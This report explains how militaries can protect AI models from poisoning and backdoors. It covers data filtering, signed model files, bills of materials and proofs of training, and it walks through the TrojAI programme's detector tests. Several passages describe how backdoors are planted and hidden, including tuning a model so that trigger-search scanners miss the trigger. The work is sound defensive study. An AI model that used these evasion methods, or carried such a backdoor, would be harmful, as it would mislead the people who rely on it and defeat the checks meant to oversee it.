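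Draganov and colleagues caught two of Betley's datasets, one about Hitler and one about Israeli dishes, using a language model that they had told what to look for. A filter based on word counts, also tuned to the attack, caught the Hitler data but missed every example in the Israeli dishes data. A defender who knows the attack may therefore be able to find such data, but real auditors seldom know it.

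Testing the trained model can reveal some of what filters miss. When Draganov and colleagues questioned models with the simpler, always-active preference, an AI judge flagged that "something is off" in every test. It also flagged 30 percent of the tests on an untouched model, a high false-alarm rate. Detection was much worse when the researchers hid the preference behind a trigger.

### Data that arrives in use

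Even with perfect training data, the drone still depends on its camera, and the intelligence officer's assistant still depends on databases and documents. An enemy may be able to corrupt these instead. In their November 2026 article, Bresnick and Probasco argue that as armed forces come to rely on AI to analyse large datasets, corrupting those datasets becomes a possible strategy of war. One country they cite as using such analysis is Iran, which has reportedly used commercial AI models to find and target US bases. They also warn of profound implications for civilian uses of data.

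Feeding an enemy false data is attractive because a force can do it without knowing which model the enemy uses, and because one false entry in a shared database can mislead every system that consults it. The damage may also outlast the first use if a contractor later trains a model on the same records. Conti's article for the Lieber Institute gives the example of surveillance software that learns from contaminated terrain data and then misreads tactical features of the battlefield.

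Defense One (2025) reports that China's armed forces are increasingly interested in "counter-data" methods and that Chinese companies already sell products for them. One company sells inflatable, full-scale decoys of radar vehicles with moving parts that an operator controls remotely. Others sell smoke generators, radar reflectors and devices that imitate the signatures of real equipment. Recent Chinese guidance also sets rules for how units collect, label and track their own data.

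Operators can apply some of the checks for training data to operational data, but they have less time and often no trusted original to compare against. A signature on a video feed can show that the pictures came from the drone's camera and that nobody altered them on the way, but not whether a vehicle in them is an inflatable decoy. For an intelligence database, restricted editing and a signed history of changes make secret alterations harder and help investigators find out who relied on a false entry.

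Retrieved documents are harder to check because the enemy may have written them. A captured order can be authentic and still contain lies, or hidden text meant to redirect the assistant. The NSA and its partners recommend content credentials, signed records of a file's origin and edits, but acknowledge that these cannot show whether the content is true.

### Cross-checking independent sources

An operator can test whether data is true by comparing it with a source that the enemy would have to corrupt separately. If a drone's detector reports an empty road and a ground radar reports ten vehicles, someone should look again before acting on either.

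The benefit can be large. If three sources each have a 5 percent chance of being wrong about the road, and their errors are unrelated, a majority of them will be wrong less than 1 percent of the time. If all three rely on the same satellite picture, the chance stays at 5 percent, however many reports agree.

The same principle applies to training data and models. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, so an attacker would have to poison many of them. The joint guidance includes this idea and proposes combining several distinct models, since poison may affect only some of them. Banerjee and Aarne suggest that governments buy from several AI developers and have the models check one another's work.

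Sources are often less independent than they look. Two intelligence reports may repeat the same informant, and rival language models learn from much of the same web text. A state can publish the same falsehood on many sites to create the agreement that the check relies on. Different sensors can also share a weakness. Defense One mentions a Chinese company that sells camouflage to hide radar, infrared and visual signatures together, so a drone that compares all three might still wrongly conclude that a field is empty.

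Cross-checking also requires a second source, which a unit may not have when it is short of time or the enemy is jamming its communications. When two sources disagree, the operator learns only that at least one of them is wrong. Choosing between them takes a third source or a person with time to investigate. Operators would learn to ignore warnings if false alarms were frequent, and an enemy could cause false alarms deliberately.

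## Signed model files and supply-chain records

Once training ends, the contractor must protect the finished model file, which is easier than judging the data used to train it. Cryptography can show that the file on a vehicle is exactly the one an authorised person approved. Buyers also want records of how the model was made, because an approved model may still be unsound.

### Hashes and digital signatures

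SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 letters and digits. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash, so this short code can identify a model of many gigabytes.

A hash doesn't show who calculated it, so the sender adds a digital signature, which relies on two mathematically linked keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and uses it to turn the hash into a signature. Anyone can have the public key and use it to check signatures, but not to make them.

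RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, works with powers and remainders. In a toy version, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign a file whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. To check it, the recipient raises 16 to the 3rd power, which gives 4,096, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the same as the hash. If someone has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the remainder no longer matches the hash.

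Anyone who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the private key from the public one. Real RSA keys use a number that may have more than 900 digits instead of 33, and finding its two factors is far beyond any ordinary computer using published methods. The scheme is secure only as long as factoring such numbers stays hard.

### From the depot to the vehicle

Suppose an unmanned ground vehicle runs a detector like the drone's, and a depot sends it a newly approved model.

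1. A depot computer calculates the hash of each file in the model, including the settings, and writes the hashes into a list called a manifest, along with a version number.
2. Two officers approve the release, and a secure device that holds the depot's private key signs the manifest.
3. The files, manifest and signature travel to the vehicle over a network or on a memory stick. The courier doesn't have to be trustworthy.
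4. The vehicle checks the signature with the depot's public key, which engineers installed earlier.
5. The vehicle calculates the hashes of the files it received, compares them with the manifest, and loads the model only if they all match.

If someone changes one weight from 0.4182 to 0.4183 while the file is in transit, the detector will probably behave as before, but the hash will be completely different and the vehicle will reject the file. A faulty memory stick that corrupts the file would have the same effect, so a rejection is not proof of an attack.

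Anyone who steals the private key can sign any model, and the vehicle will accept it. The attackers in the LiteLLM case used a stolen publishing key in much the same way. Once the depot discovers the theft, it has to tell every vehicle to stop trusting the old public key, and a vehicle that is out of contact won't get the message.

A contractor's employee could plant a backdoor by poisoning the training data before the depot signs the model. Every check would still pass, because the signature only confirms that the file on the vehicle is the one the depot signed.

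An attacker can also reinstall an older model with a known weakness, because its signature is still valid. To prevent this, the vehicle has to record the latest version it has loaded and reject anything older. When engineers fine-tune a vendor's model or compress it to fit the vehicle's processor, the vendor's signature doesn't cover the new file, so the depot has to sign it and keep a record linking it to the original. The signature check covers only what the vehicle loads, so showing what is running afterwards requires attestation.

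### Model signing and safe file formats

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, maintains an open standard for signing models. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the standard's software in April 2025, for models of any size or format. The software works much like the depot example, and the manifest lists the path and hash of every file in the model (Red Hat, *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore*).

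Publishers can sign with their own keys or through Sigstore, a free service that ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log. Publishers can check the log for signatures they didn't make. The commands shown in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* require the person checking a model to specify whose signature to expect. Otherwise, a tampered model could pass the check because an impostor had validly signed it under their own name. Armed forces would probably prefer their own keys, since an enemy could learn from a public log when a weapon's model changes.

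Some large publishers have begun to adopt the standard. NVIDIA, one of the eight companies with agreements to deploy AI on the Pentagon's classified networks, has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) reports that Google's Kaggle, another model-sharing site, has also integrated the standard. But signatures help only the customers who check them, and there is little evidence on how many do. The page for the software's October 2025 release, Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), still labels it "alpha", or early-stage.

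A signature also doesn't make a file safe to open. Many developers save models in pickle, a format of the Python programming language that can contain instructions as well as numbers. A computer may run those instructions as soon as it loads the file, which is how the malicious uploads on model-sharing sites work. Safetensors, a format from the company Hugging Face, holds only the weights and a description of their layout, so loading it shouldn't run any code from the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Christou and colleagues, 2025) found that 44.9 percent of popular models on Hugging Face's site still used pickle.

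A military buyer has little reason to accept pickle files, because switching to a safe format is easy and removes a real danger. The switch does not protect against backdoors, because a poisoned model's weights are ordinary numbers that a safe format can also store.

### Bills of materials

For the vehicle's detector, an AI bill of materials might name the base network and its publisher, the image datasets and their hashes, the labelling firm, the training code and the conversion tool. CycloneDX and SPDX, two established formats for listing software components, now have fields for models and datasets, so a buyer's software can read and search the list.

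The list is most useful after something goes wrong. Banerjee and Aarne imagine that Chinese intelligence backdoors a coding agent, which then writes subtle flaws into American software for nine months before the agent's maker finds out. Companies then have to rewrite years of infrastructure because they can't tell which code is safe. With good records, they could at least find the systems the agent had worked on. If a labelling firm turned out to employ a saboteur, an armed force with complete bills of materials could find every detector that used the firm's labels in an afternoon.

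A bill of materials is only as reliable as the supplier who fills it in, and suppliers often lack the information to do so accurately because the public datasets they start from have poor records. *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) traced more than 1,800 text datasets. On popular hosting sites, more than 70 percent had no stated licence, and more than half of the stated licences were wrong. A licence is one of the easier things to record, so records of who wrote or altered the data are unlikely to be better.

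Someone can also alter the list after the supplier writes it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) therefore proposes extending signing from model files to the records that describe them. The joint guidance from the NSA and its partners also calls for signed records, but only for data. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning*, the supply-chain guidance that Australia's cyber security agency published in October 2025, covers models, software, hardware and outside services as well as data. None of this guidance obliges a vendor to hand over its records.

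### Proving how a model was trained

A signed bill of materials is still only the supplier's claim about what went into a model. Researchers have tried to replace it with a proof that particular training data produced particular weights.

It is hard to check a model by repeating its training and comparing the results. Computers round numbers as they calculate, and different processors add them in different orders, so small discrepancies accumulate over thousands of steps. Two runs on the same data can therefore end with different weights and completely different hashes, even if nobody has tampered with either.

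Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) largely solved this problem for small models in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final model needs, rounds the results at set points, and records which way it rounded values that were close to the boundary. An auditor who repeats the training using this record gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of processor. The method worked across three types of NVIDIA processor, for an image classifier with 23 million weights and a language model with 117 million. The drawback is that the auditor has to repeat the whole training run.

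In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) proposed a check that needs less computing. The trainer commits in advance to the random numbers that determine the model's starting weights and the order of the data, and saves copies of the model at intervals during training. The trainer then gives an auditor the data, the code and the saved copies. The auditor can repeat a few stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved copies, allowing for small rounding differences. Repeating a tenth of the run takes about a tenth of the original computing.

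The auditor can also test whether a saved copy of the model had just trained on the documents the trainer claims. Language models are unusually good at predicting text they have just trained on, though this advantage later partly fades. The copy should therefore predict the claimed documents better than other text. If it doesn't, it probably trained on something else. This test requires no retraining and caught a wide range of faked records. The main experiments used a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights, about a hundredth the size of the largest model in Souly and colleagues' poisoning study.

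Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect small additions to the data, and therefore can't yet detect backdoors. This is a serious limitation for a commander, because 250 poisoned documents are a very small addition. The method is better suited to finding large discrepancies, such as a developer leaving out a whole collection of data.

Both approaches require the vendor to show an auditor its data and model. A zero-knowledge proof lets the vendor keep both private while proving mathematically that it followed the stated procedure. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) presents such a system. Checking a proof took 130 milliseconds, but producing one took about 15 minutes for each training step of an image classifier with 10 million weights. At that rate, proving a modest run of 10,000 steps would take more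 than 100 days.

A contractor could afford to have someone repeat the training of a small detector, and a military buyer could reasonably ask for this. But even a perfect proof shows only that the stated data produced the model, which will still have a backdoor if that data contains poison nobody has noticed.

### Open-weight models from abroad

A valid signature from Alibaba on one of its Qwen models would prove that Alibaba released the model. It would not help a contractor decide whether to trust Alibaba, or determine whether the Chinese government had influenced the training.

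In November 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on China obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and inventory, as Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*.

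The chairmen compare the trend to the spread of Huawei's cheap network equipment, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove. They expect models to be harder to trace than that equipment, because a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. A defence contractor might avoid Chinese models in its weapons but still write the weapons' software with a coding tool built on one. The chairmen found that Chinese models are already in wide use and that much of this use is hard to track, which suggests that few companies keep complete bills of materials.

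Hashes are little help in tracing such models. A list of hashes of known Chinese models would catch exact copies, but even light fine-tuning changes the file's hash. Because fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, an investigator can sometimes identify the original model by comparing its weights with those of the fine-tuned one.

The chairmen also warn that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss. This is plausible, but it is true of any model with a backdoor, wherever it comes from. Much of their case rests on commercial dependence, Chinese developers' copying of American models, and freely available hacking capabilities. These concerns are serious, but they are not evidence that anyone has planted a trigger.

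One advantage of open weights for integrity is that a buyer can hash the file, keep it on its own computers and search it for tampering. The buyer can do none of this with an American model that the vendor offers only through its own servers. A foreign open-weight model might therefore be easier to check for a low-risk task on an isolated network. For targeting or intelligence work, the supplier's motive and opportunity to plant a backdoor matter more than ease of checking, because no inspection can rule a backdoor out.

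### Weapons outlive signature schemes

Cryptographic methods don't last as long as some military aircraft. The B-52 bomber has been in service since 1955. MD5, a hash function published in 1992, was in wide use when researchers produced two different files with the same MD5 hash in 2004. The makers of Flame, a spying program discovered in 2012, used this weakness to forge a certificate that made their code look like genuine Microsoft software.

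AI may shorten these lifetimes. On December 2, 2026, the White House cyber office, the NSA and CISA disclosed in their *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* that American AI companies had made discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods, so a commander can't tell from the announcement whether a particular vehicle's signatures are at risk.

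*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes one outside cryptographer's inference that the attack may affect widely used 256-bit elliptic curves, the basis of many modern signatures. Another security expert reported hearing from a source that one such curve was broken. Neither account is confirmation, but if they are right, the attack could directly affect model signing, because Sigstore's tools commonly use a curve of this kind.

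Anthropic and OpenAI say the weaknesses don't affect the US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics. Cryptographers designed these standards to resist quantum computers, which could in theory solve the problems behind both RSA and elliptic curves. Both companies now plan to finish switching their own systems to the standards in the first half of 2027, years earlier than previously planned.

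Secret messages are already at risk because an enemy can record them now and decrypt them later. A forger can't change what a vehicle loaded last year, but once the signature scheme fails, the forger can sign any new model in the depot's name. The depot therefore has to replace its signatures before then, including those on old models that it still wants vehicles to accept.

Switching to a new signature scheme starts with an inventory of every device that checks signatures and the method each one uses. The depot then creates new keys, gives each vehicle the new public key and software that can use it, and signs all approved models again. During the transition, it can sign each model with both the old and new schemes. After the transition, every vehicle has to stop accepting the old signatures, or a forger could keep using the broken scheme.

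A common elliptic-curve signature takes 64 bytes, while one from the strongest version of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, takes 4,627. The extra size is negligible next to a model file, but it can be a problem for a small chip that checks signatures at start-up. Some chips have the old public key or checking method permanently built in, so engineers can't update it. The NSA's December guidance tells operators to identify equipment they can't patch and decide what to do about it, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the guidance suggests larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet.

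From January 1, 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms. Sources differ on the deadline for existing systems. Otto gives 2030 for the whole federal government, while Matishak and Martin give 2035 and say the most important systems must switch their signatures by 2031. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *NIST starts the countdown to retire quantum-vulnerable encryption* that NIST set out its own migration deadlines in October. By early December, NIST was already preparing a faster timetable.

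The replacements may fail too. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme that no production system used. In late November, Anthropic published research that made it somewhat less confident in the long-term security of the mathematics behind ML-DSA, although NIST still trusts the standard. The NSA also approves signatures that depend only on hash functions, so such an attack wouldn't affect them. Each key for these signatures can sign only a limited number of files, which is acceptable for a depot that releases a few models a year. For a vehicle that will serve for 30 years, it is at least as important that engineers can replace the signature scheme and the vehicle's stored public key without replacing the hardware.

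## Searching a trained model for hidden triggers

A buyer who receives a model without its training data can still examine the model itself. TrojAI, IARPA's programme on hidden tampering, set out to learn how well this works. *TrojAI* (2024) describes the goal as software to estimate the chance that a finished model contains a backdoor, so that engineers could catch it before deployment. The search for poisoned data was mostly left to others. In 2022 IARPA extended the programme to more kinds of AI and to repairing backdoored models.

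### How NIST tested the detectors

Researchers easily overrate a detector that they have tuned on models they know well, so NIST, which ran the tests, scored detectors on models it kept secret. Each round covered one kind of AI. In a typical round, the testers trained a batch of models, about half of them with backdoors, and split the batch into three sets. They published the training set and identified which of its models had backdoors, so that teams could develop their detectors. They scored the detectors on a secret test set. They held back a third set to check whether a team had gradually tuned its detector to the test set through repeated submissions.

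According to Majurski, Juba and colleagues, each team packaged its detector as self-contained software, and NIST ran it on the secret models and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Reese and colleagues add that NIST disconnected the software from the internet during the run so that nothing about the test models could leak out. Because the teams never handled the secret models, no researcher could study a suspicious one by hand. Manual study would have defeated the purpose of testing automatic tools. IARPA says the testers analysed the results after each round to learn the conditions under which the detectors worked.

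NIST and its partners built 19,264 models in all.

| Kind of AI | Models | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised language processing | 6,882 | Judging whether a review is positive |
| Image classification | 6,790 | Naming a traffic sign |
| Cyber security | 2,568 | Telling malicious PDF files from harmless ones |
| Reinforcement learning | 1,912 | Steering a simulated agent around lava |
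| Object detection | 918 | Finding and labelling each object in a street scene |
| Large language models | 194 | Following a user's instructions |

Large language models made up only 1 percent of the total, and the biggest had 9 billion weights. The programme's evidence is therefore much stronger for systems like the drone's detector than for systems like the intelligence officer's assistant.

The early triggers were simple, such as a coloured polygon on a traffic sign. Later ones worked only on one type of sign, only in one position or only in one colour. Some were filters that gave the whole picture a sepia tint. In the object detection rounds, some triggers made a single object disappear from the results. In one picture of a herd, the model drew a box around every zebra except the one with a patch on it. A drone operator would worry most about this kind of failure, because there would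 be no box to question.

The testers also made the task harder over time by publishing fewer training models. In some later rounds they released just one clean model and one backdoored model, since a real buyer won't have hundreds of labelled examples.

NIST eventually scored detectors mainly by ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. An ROC-AUC of 1.0 is perfect, and 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. An earlier measure, cross-entropy, penalized confident mistakes so heavily that teams spent much of their time adjusting their detectors' confidence levels. ROC-AUC avoids this problem, but it doesn't determine how high a suspicion score should be before someone raises an alarm.

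### Weight analysis

Weight analysis searches a model's weights for traces of a backdoor without running the model. The simplest version in TrojAI, from the University of California, San Diego, examines only the network's last layer, which has one row of weights for each label. If a trigger has to turn every kind of picture into "truck", the "truck" row must respond to a far wider range of features than the other rows, so it accumulates large positive weights. An inspector adds up each row and checks whether one total is unusually high. This works only for triggers that affect every kind of input.

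Most backdoors leave fainter traces, which an inspector can find only by comparing many models:

1. Collect models of the same kind as the suspect one, some clean and some with known backdoors.
2. For each layer of each model, calculate summary figures such as the largest weight, the average and the spread. Many teams also used singular values, which describe how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.
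3. Train a simple classifier to tell the clean models from the backdoored ones by these figures.
4. Calculate the same figures for the suspect model and feed them to the classifier, which returns a suspicion score.

The order of the neurons in a network is arbitrary, so two networks can do identical calculations with their neurons in different orders. Summary figures such as the average weight don't depend on the order, but any method that compares individual weights has to account for it.

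*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a detection method that needs no knowledge of the trigger or of the model's outputs. It uses the 1,000 individual weights that best separate clean models from backdoored ones. Because neurons can be in a different order in each model, the method can first sort the weights in each layer by size. For models trained from random weights, sorting raised the ROC-AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 on one set that classified handwritten digits, and from 0.44 to 0.90 on another that classified traffic signs. For models fine-tuned from existing ones, the weights already line up and sorting discards useful information. It lowered the ROC-AUC from 1.0 to 0.80 on one such set.

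If the drone's contractor fine-tuned a known public network, an inspector can also subtract the original weights and study only what the contractor changed, which makes the model easier to check. This helps only if the original network was clean, because subtraction would cancel out any backdoor it already contained.

Weight analysis can be fast and accurate, but its accuracy varies widely from one set of models to another. A team from the International Computer Science Institute scored 0.99 on classifiers that detect malicious PDF files and needed about ten minutes for the whole set. The same team scored 0.75 in the object detection round of February 2023. The linear method scored between 0.51 and 0.56 in that round, barely better than guessing, after scoring 0.96 in the previous object detection round.

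All the models in the earlier round came from two designs and a single dataset, so a classifier trained on some of them had already seen models similar to the rest. The later round mixed several designs and datasets. An armed force that buys detectors from many suppliers faces a situation more like the later round, and it would also have to build its own collection of backdoored models for training.

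Backdoors also appear to be harder to detect in larger models. When Reese and colleagues compared models trained on the same data with the same type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. A large network has more capacity than its task requires, so an attacker can spread the backdoor thinly over many weights. They caution that other things also change with size, such as how many figures the classifier has to consider and how many examples it needs. The trend is still a bad sign for applying the method to a frontier model.

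Even when weight analysis works, it produces only a score, so a commander who rejects a supplier's model because of that score has no other evidence to show the supplier.

### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion can supply that evidence, because it tries to reconstruct the trigger. Many later versions build on Neural Cleanse, a method for image classifiers that Wang and colleagues published in 2019. Making a clean model label every picture "truck" should require a large change to the pictures, but a small patch is enough if an attacker has built in a shortcut to that label.

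For each label, a computer searches for a mask and a pattern. The mask, m, has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which sets how much of the original to cover. The pattern, p, contains the colours to cover it with. Applying them to a picture x gives an altered picture x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · p

A pixel with a mask value of 0 stays as it was, one with a value of 1 takes the pattern's colour, and one with 0.5 becomes an even blend. If f is the model and t is the label under test, the computer looks for the mask and pattern that minimise this quantity over a set of clean pictures:

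loss(f(x′), t) + λ · |m|

The loss is low when the model gives the altered pictures the label t. The term |m| is the sum of all the mask values, so it grows as the mask covers more pixels, and λ sets how strongly the search penalizes that coverage. Like training, the search proceeds by small adjustments, but the computer adjusts the mask and pattern while keeping the model's weights fixed.

The computer repeats the search for every label and compares the sizes of the masks. Suppose a classifier distinguishes seven types of vehicle, and six need masks of 84, 90, 95, 100, 105 and 115 pixels, while "truck" needs only 12. The median of the seven is 95. The median distance from it is 10 pixels, which Neural Cleanse multiplies by 1.4826 to make it comparable to a standard deviation, giving a unit of about 15 pixels. The "truck" mask is 83 pixels below the median, or 5.6 units. Neural Cleanse flags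 any label more than 2 units below, so "truck" probably has a backdoor, and the inspector has an approximate picture of its trigger.

An analyst can paste a reconstructed trigger onto new images and watch the model fail, which is far more persuasive than a score. However, it can be hard to recognise the original trigger from its reconstruction. One TrojAI group used an image generator to tidy up its reconstructions and entered them in a competition, in which 100 people tried to pick the right trigger from eight options. For a patch showing a clownfish, 92 percent succeeded, but for a texture of elephant skin only 5 percent did, fewer than would be expected from guessing.

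The method depends on the trigger being small and consistent. A sepia filter is not small, because its mask covers every pixel. TrojAI's teams responded with versions that search for changes in the network's internal features, or in other descriptions of a picture such as its frequencies. If a trigger turns only tanks into trucks, the computer also has to test each ordered pair of labels, which means 42 searches for seven labels.

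Object detectors take even longer to scan, because each picture contains many boxes. In the August 2022 round, NIST allowed ten minutes per model, while existing scanners would have taken 50 hours on average. A team from Purdue University and the University of Massachusetts cut the time to a few hundred seconds with ODSCAN, which drops unpromising boxes early.

Text poses a different problem because a word, unlike a colour, cannot be changed slightly. The same team's PICCOLO replaces the unknown trigger word with a blend of every word in the vocabulary and gradually adjusts the proportions. It then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to the words with the largest shares. It scored about 0.9 on thousands of language-processing models.

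Attackers can also make a model misbehave only when two triggers appear together. SRI International studied this in models that answer questions about pictures, with one trigger in the picture and the other in the question. Searching for both triggers together raised the ROC-AUC for detecting compromised models from 0.6 to 0.92.

The table gives the best scores that Reese and colleagues list for each approach in four rounds.

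| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

Neither approach is better in every case. Trigger inversion held up much better in the varied February 2023 round, which is a good reason to prefer it for a detector of unknown origin. Both did poorly on the models that looked for hostile network traffic, a task that matters to armed forces and operators of critical infrastructure.

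Most of the attacks behind these scores were also not designed to evade the detectors. TrojAI researchers showed that an attacker can change how a model responds to inputs close to the trigger, so that a search by small adjustments no longer finds the trigger but the backdoor still works. An intelligence service that knows which scanner a buyer uses could use this method against it.

### Perfect scores on language models, and weaker backdoors

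In the large language model round of April 2024, the top four detectors all achieved a ROC-AUC of 1.0. But the test set contained only 12 models, and NIST included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95 percent of the time.

The backdoors were also unusually easy to expose. Each linked a fixed trigger phrase to a fixed response, and the models had learned these phrases so thoroughly that they revealed them. For example, given only the word "mercury", the model would complete the trigger "mercury laboratory thermometer", which an ordinary model would rarely do.

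The Purdue team's detector, BAIT, exploited the same weakness in the responses. It searches for the sentence the attacker wanted the model to produce, rather than for the trigger. For each word in the vocabulary, it gives the model ordinary prompts, adds that word as the start of an answer, and checks whether the model continues with suspicious certainty regardless of the prompt. On a wider set of 125 models, BAIT averaged 0.98, while older methods adapted for the purpose averaged 0.61.

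A method like this works only if the model has a fixed sentence to repeat. The testers later trained models that answered a question correctly and then, if the trigger was present, advertised a fictional product. These models wrote new advertisements to suit each question, including ones that had never appeared in their training. An assistant that slants an intelligence assessment would be more like these models than those of April 2024, because it would have no single sentence to repeat.

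Reese and colleagues also tested the four perfect detectors on less reliable backdoors. NIST had trained some models for the April 2024 round but left them out because their triggers worked too seldom. The researchers chose 12 of these models in which every trigger worked less than 95 percent of the time. The detectors' scores varied widely, and the worst was roughly that of guessing.

Twelve models are too few for a firm conclusion, and an earlier experiment points the other way. In a round on question answering, the researchers ran every team's detectors on models with much weaker backdoors. Most of these backdoors scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale where the original round had required at least 0.75. The median detector's ROC-AUC fell by less than 0.05, so a weak backdoor is not always well hidden. But a perfect score on strong backdoors does not carry over to weak ones, and an attacker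 may be content with a weak one, since a trigger that works a third of the time will still work often if thousands of officers use the same assistant.

The programme's tone changed over the years. In 2024 its manager, Kristopher Reese, told IARPA that the team was making great strides in proving that "this is not an unsolvable problem". The final report calls large language models "a Security Crisis" and warns that subtle triggers, such as abstract ideas or the course of a conversation, make traditional detection methods obsolete. Both judgements can be fair, since Reese's optimism fits the small, specialised models that made up nearly all of TrojAI's tests.

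### Linear probes

A linear probe examines a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that its layers compute as it processes an input. If a backdoor is about to take effect, these numbers may differ from the usual ones in a consistent way.

To build a probe, researchers run the model on many inputs that set off the backdoor and average the activations. They do the same for inputs that don't set it off, then subtract the second average from the first:

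w = (mean activation on triggered inputs) − (mean activation on clean inputs)

The score for a new input with activations h is the dot product w · h, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. Suppose each list had only two entries, and the triggered mean was (3, 1) and the clean mean (1, 1). Then w, the difference between the means, is (2, 0). An input with activations (2.8, 0.5) scores 5.6, and one with (0.9, 1.4) scores 1.8. A threshold of 4, halfway between the scores of the two means, would flag only the first input. Real models have thousands of entries per layer, but the arithmetic is the same.

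TrojAI's researchers trained probes for every backdoor in 40 of the models built for the April 2024 round, with a separate probe after each of the 32 layers. A probe might simply learn to detect the trigger's last word, so they also put that word by itself into the clean inputs. Probes on the raw input then did no better than guessing, as expected, but performance rose sharply over the first few layers and levelled off after the fourth. The model had apparently detected the whole trigger by then, well before it produced any output.

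The probes' performance depended mostly on how the testers had trained the backdoor. The best probe for each backdoor averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.998 when the unwanted response always came straight after the trigger in the training data, and 0.865 when it could come anywhere later in the text. These averages are slightly inflated because the researchers picked the best layer for each backdoor after seeing the results.

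The probes also needed inputs containing the real trigger. A buyer who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have these, and one who knows the trigger phrase could search incoming text for it instead. Each backdoor had its own probes, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe built for one trigger would react to another. It does show that a backdoor can leave a clear internal signal, which a method that needs less prior knowledge might one day find.

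One attempt at such a method failed. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into thousands of separate features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas such as quantity or music. They hoped to find a feature that represented the trigger in a backdoored question-answering model. The features differed between the backdoored model and a clean one, but they differed just as much on harmless inputs, so the researchers could not tie any of them to the backdoor.

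### Overfitting and combined detectors

A detector overfits if it memorises the models it learned from instead of learning what backdoors have in common. In the image round of February 2021, three early submissions from one team did very well on the published models and poorly on the secret ones. The team's next submission did worse on the published models but better on the secret ones, which suggests that this detector had learned something more general. The detectors that NIST examined did not score noticeably better on the test set than on the set held back as a check, so repeated submissions had apparently not revealed the test answers.

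Doing well on secret models from the same round is still a modest achievement. The testers ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two. One team's December 2020 entry, which had done well in its own round, did poorly on the models from August 2020 and February 2021. Another team's detectors generalized better with each round. Adapting a method from images to language took the teams substantial further work.

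The testers also looked for the features of a model that reduced detectors' accuracy. In the February 2021 round, the network's design and the background pictures shifted the accuracy of the best detectors by less than 1 percent on average, while the share of training pictures that contained the trigger shifted it by about 8 percent. This is a problem for buyers, who can usually find out a network's design but not how an attacker poisoned it. The finding is tentative because the analysis covered only 288 models, out of about 900 million possible combinations of settings.

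Stacked detectors, in which one program learns how to weigh the scores of several others, did better than single detectors on the test models, but their performance on the held-back models varied. Combinations of detectors from different teams beat those from a single team, presumably because different methods make different mistakes. A buyer could also use the methods in sequence, screening every model with fast weight analysis and then running trigger inversion on the suspicious ones. This saves computing time but misses any backdoor that the weight analysis does not flag.

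### Natural trojans and false alarms

False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI, and many came from natural trojans, which are shortcuts that a clean model learns from its data. For example, trigger inversion might find a small patch that makes a detector call every truck a tank. If the patch resembles a gun barrel, the model may have just learned that tanks have barrels. A planted trigger is more likely if the patch is a yellow square, which neither vehicle has.

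The Purdue team automated this reasoning in a tool called Ex-Ray. It identifies the neurons that distinguish real trucks from real tanks, then the neurons that the patch affects. If the two groups largely overlap, the patch imitates a genuine difference between the vehicles, and Ex-Ray treats it as natural. Adding this check improved the accuracy of several existing scanners by 2 to 41 percent.

The check helps an investigator determine whether a supplier has cheated. But an enemy can also exploit a natural trojan, so a scanner that dismisses one as a false alarm should still report it to whoever is responsible for the model's reliability.

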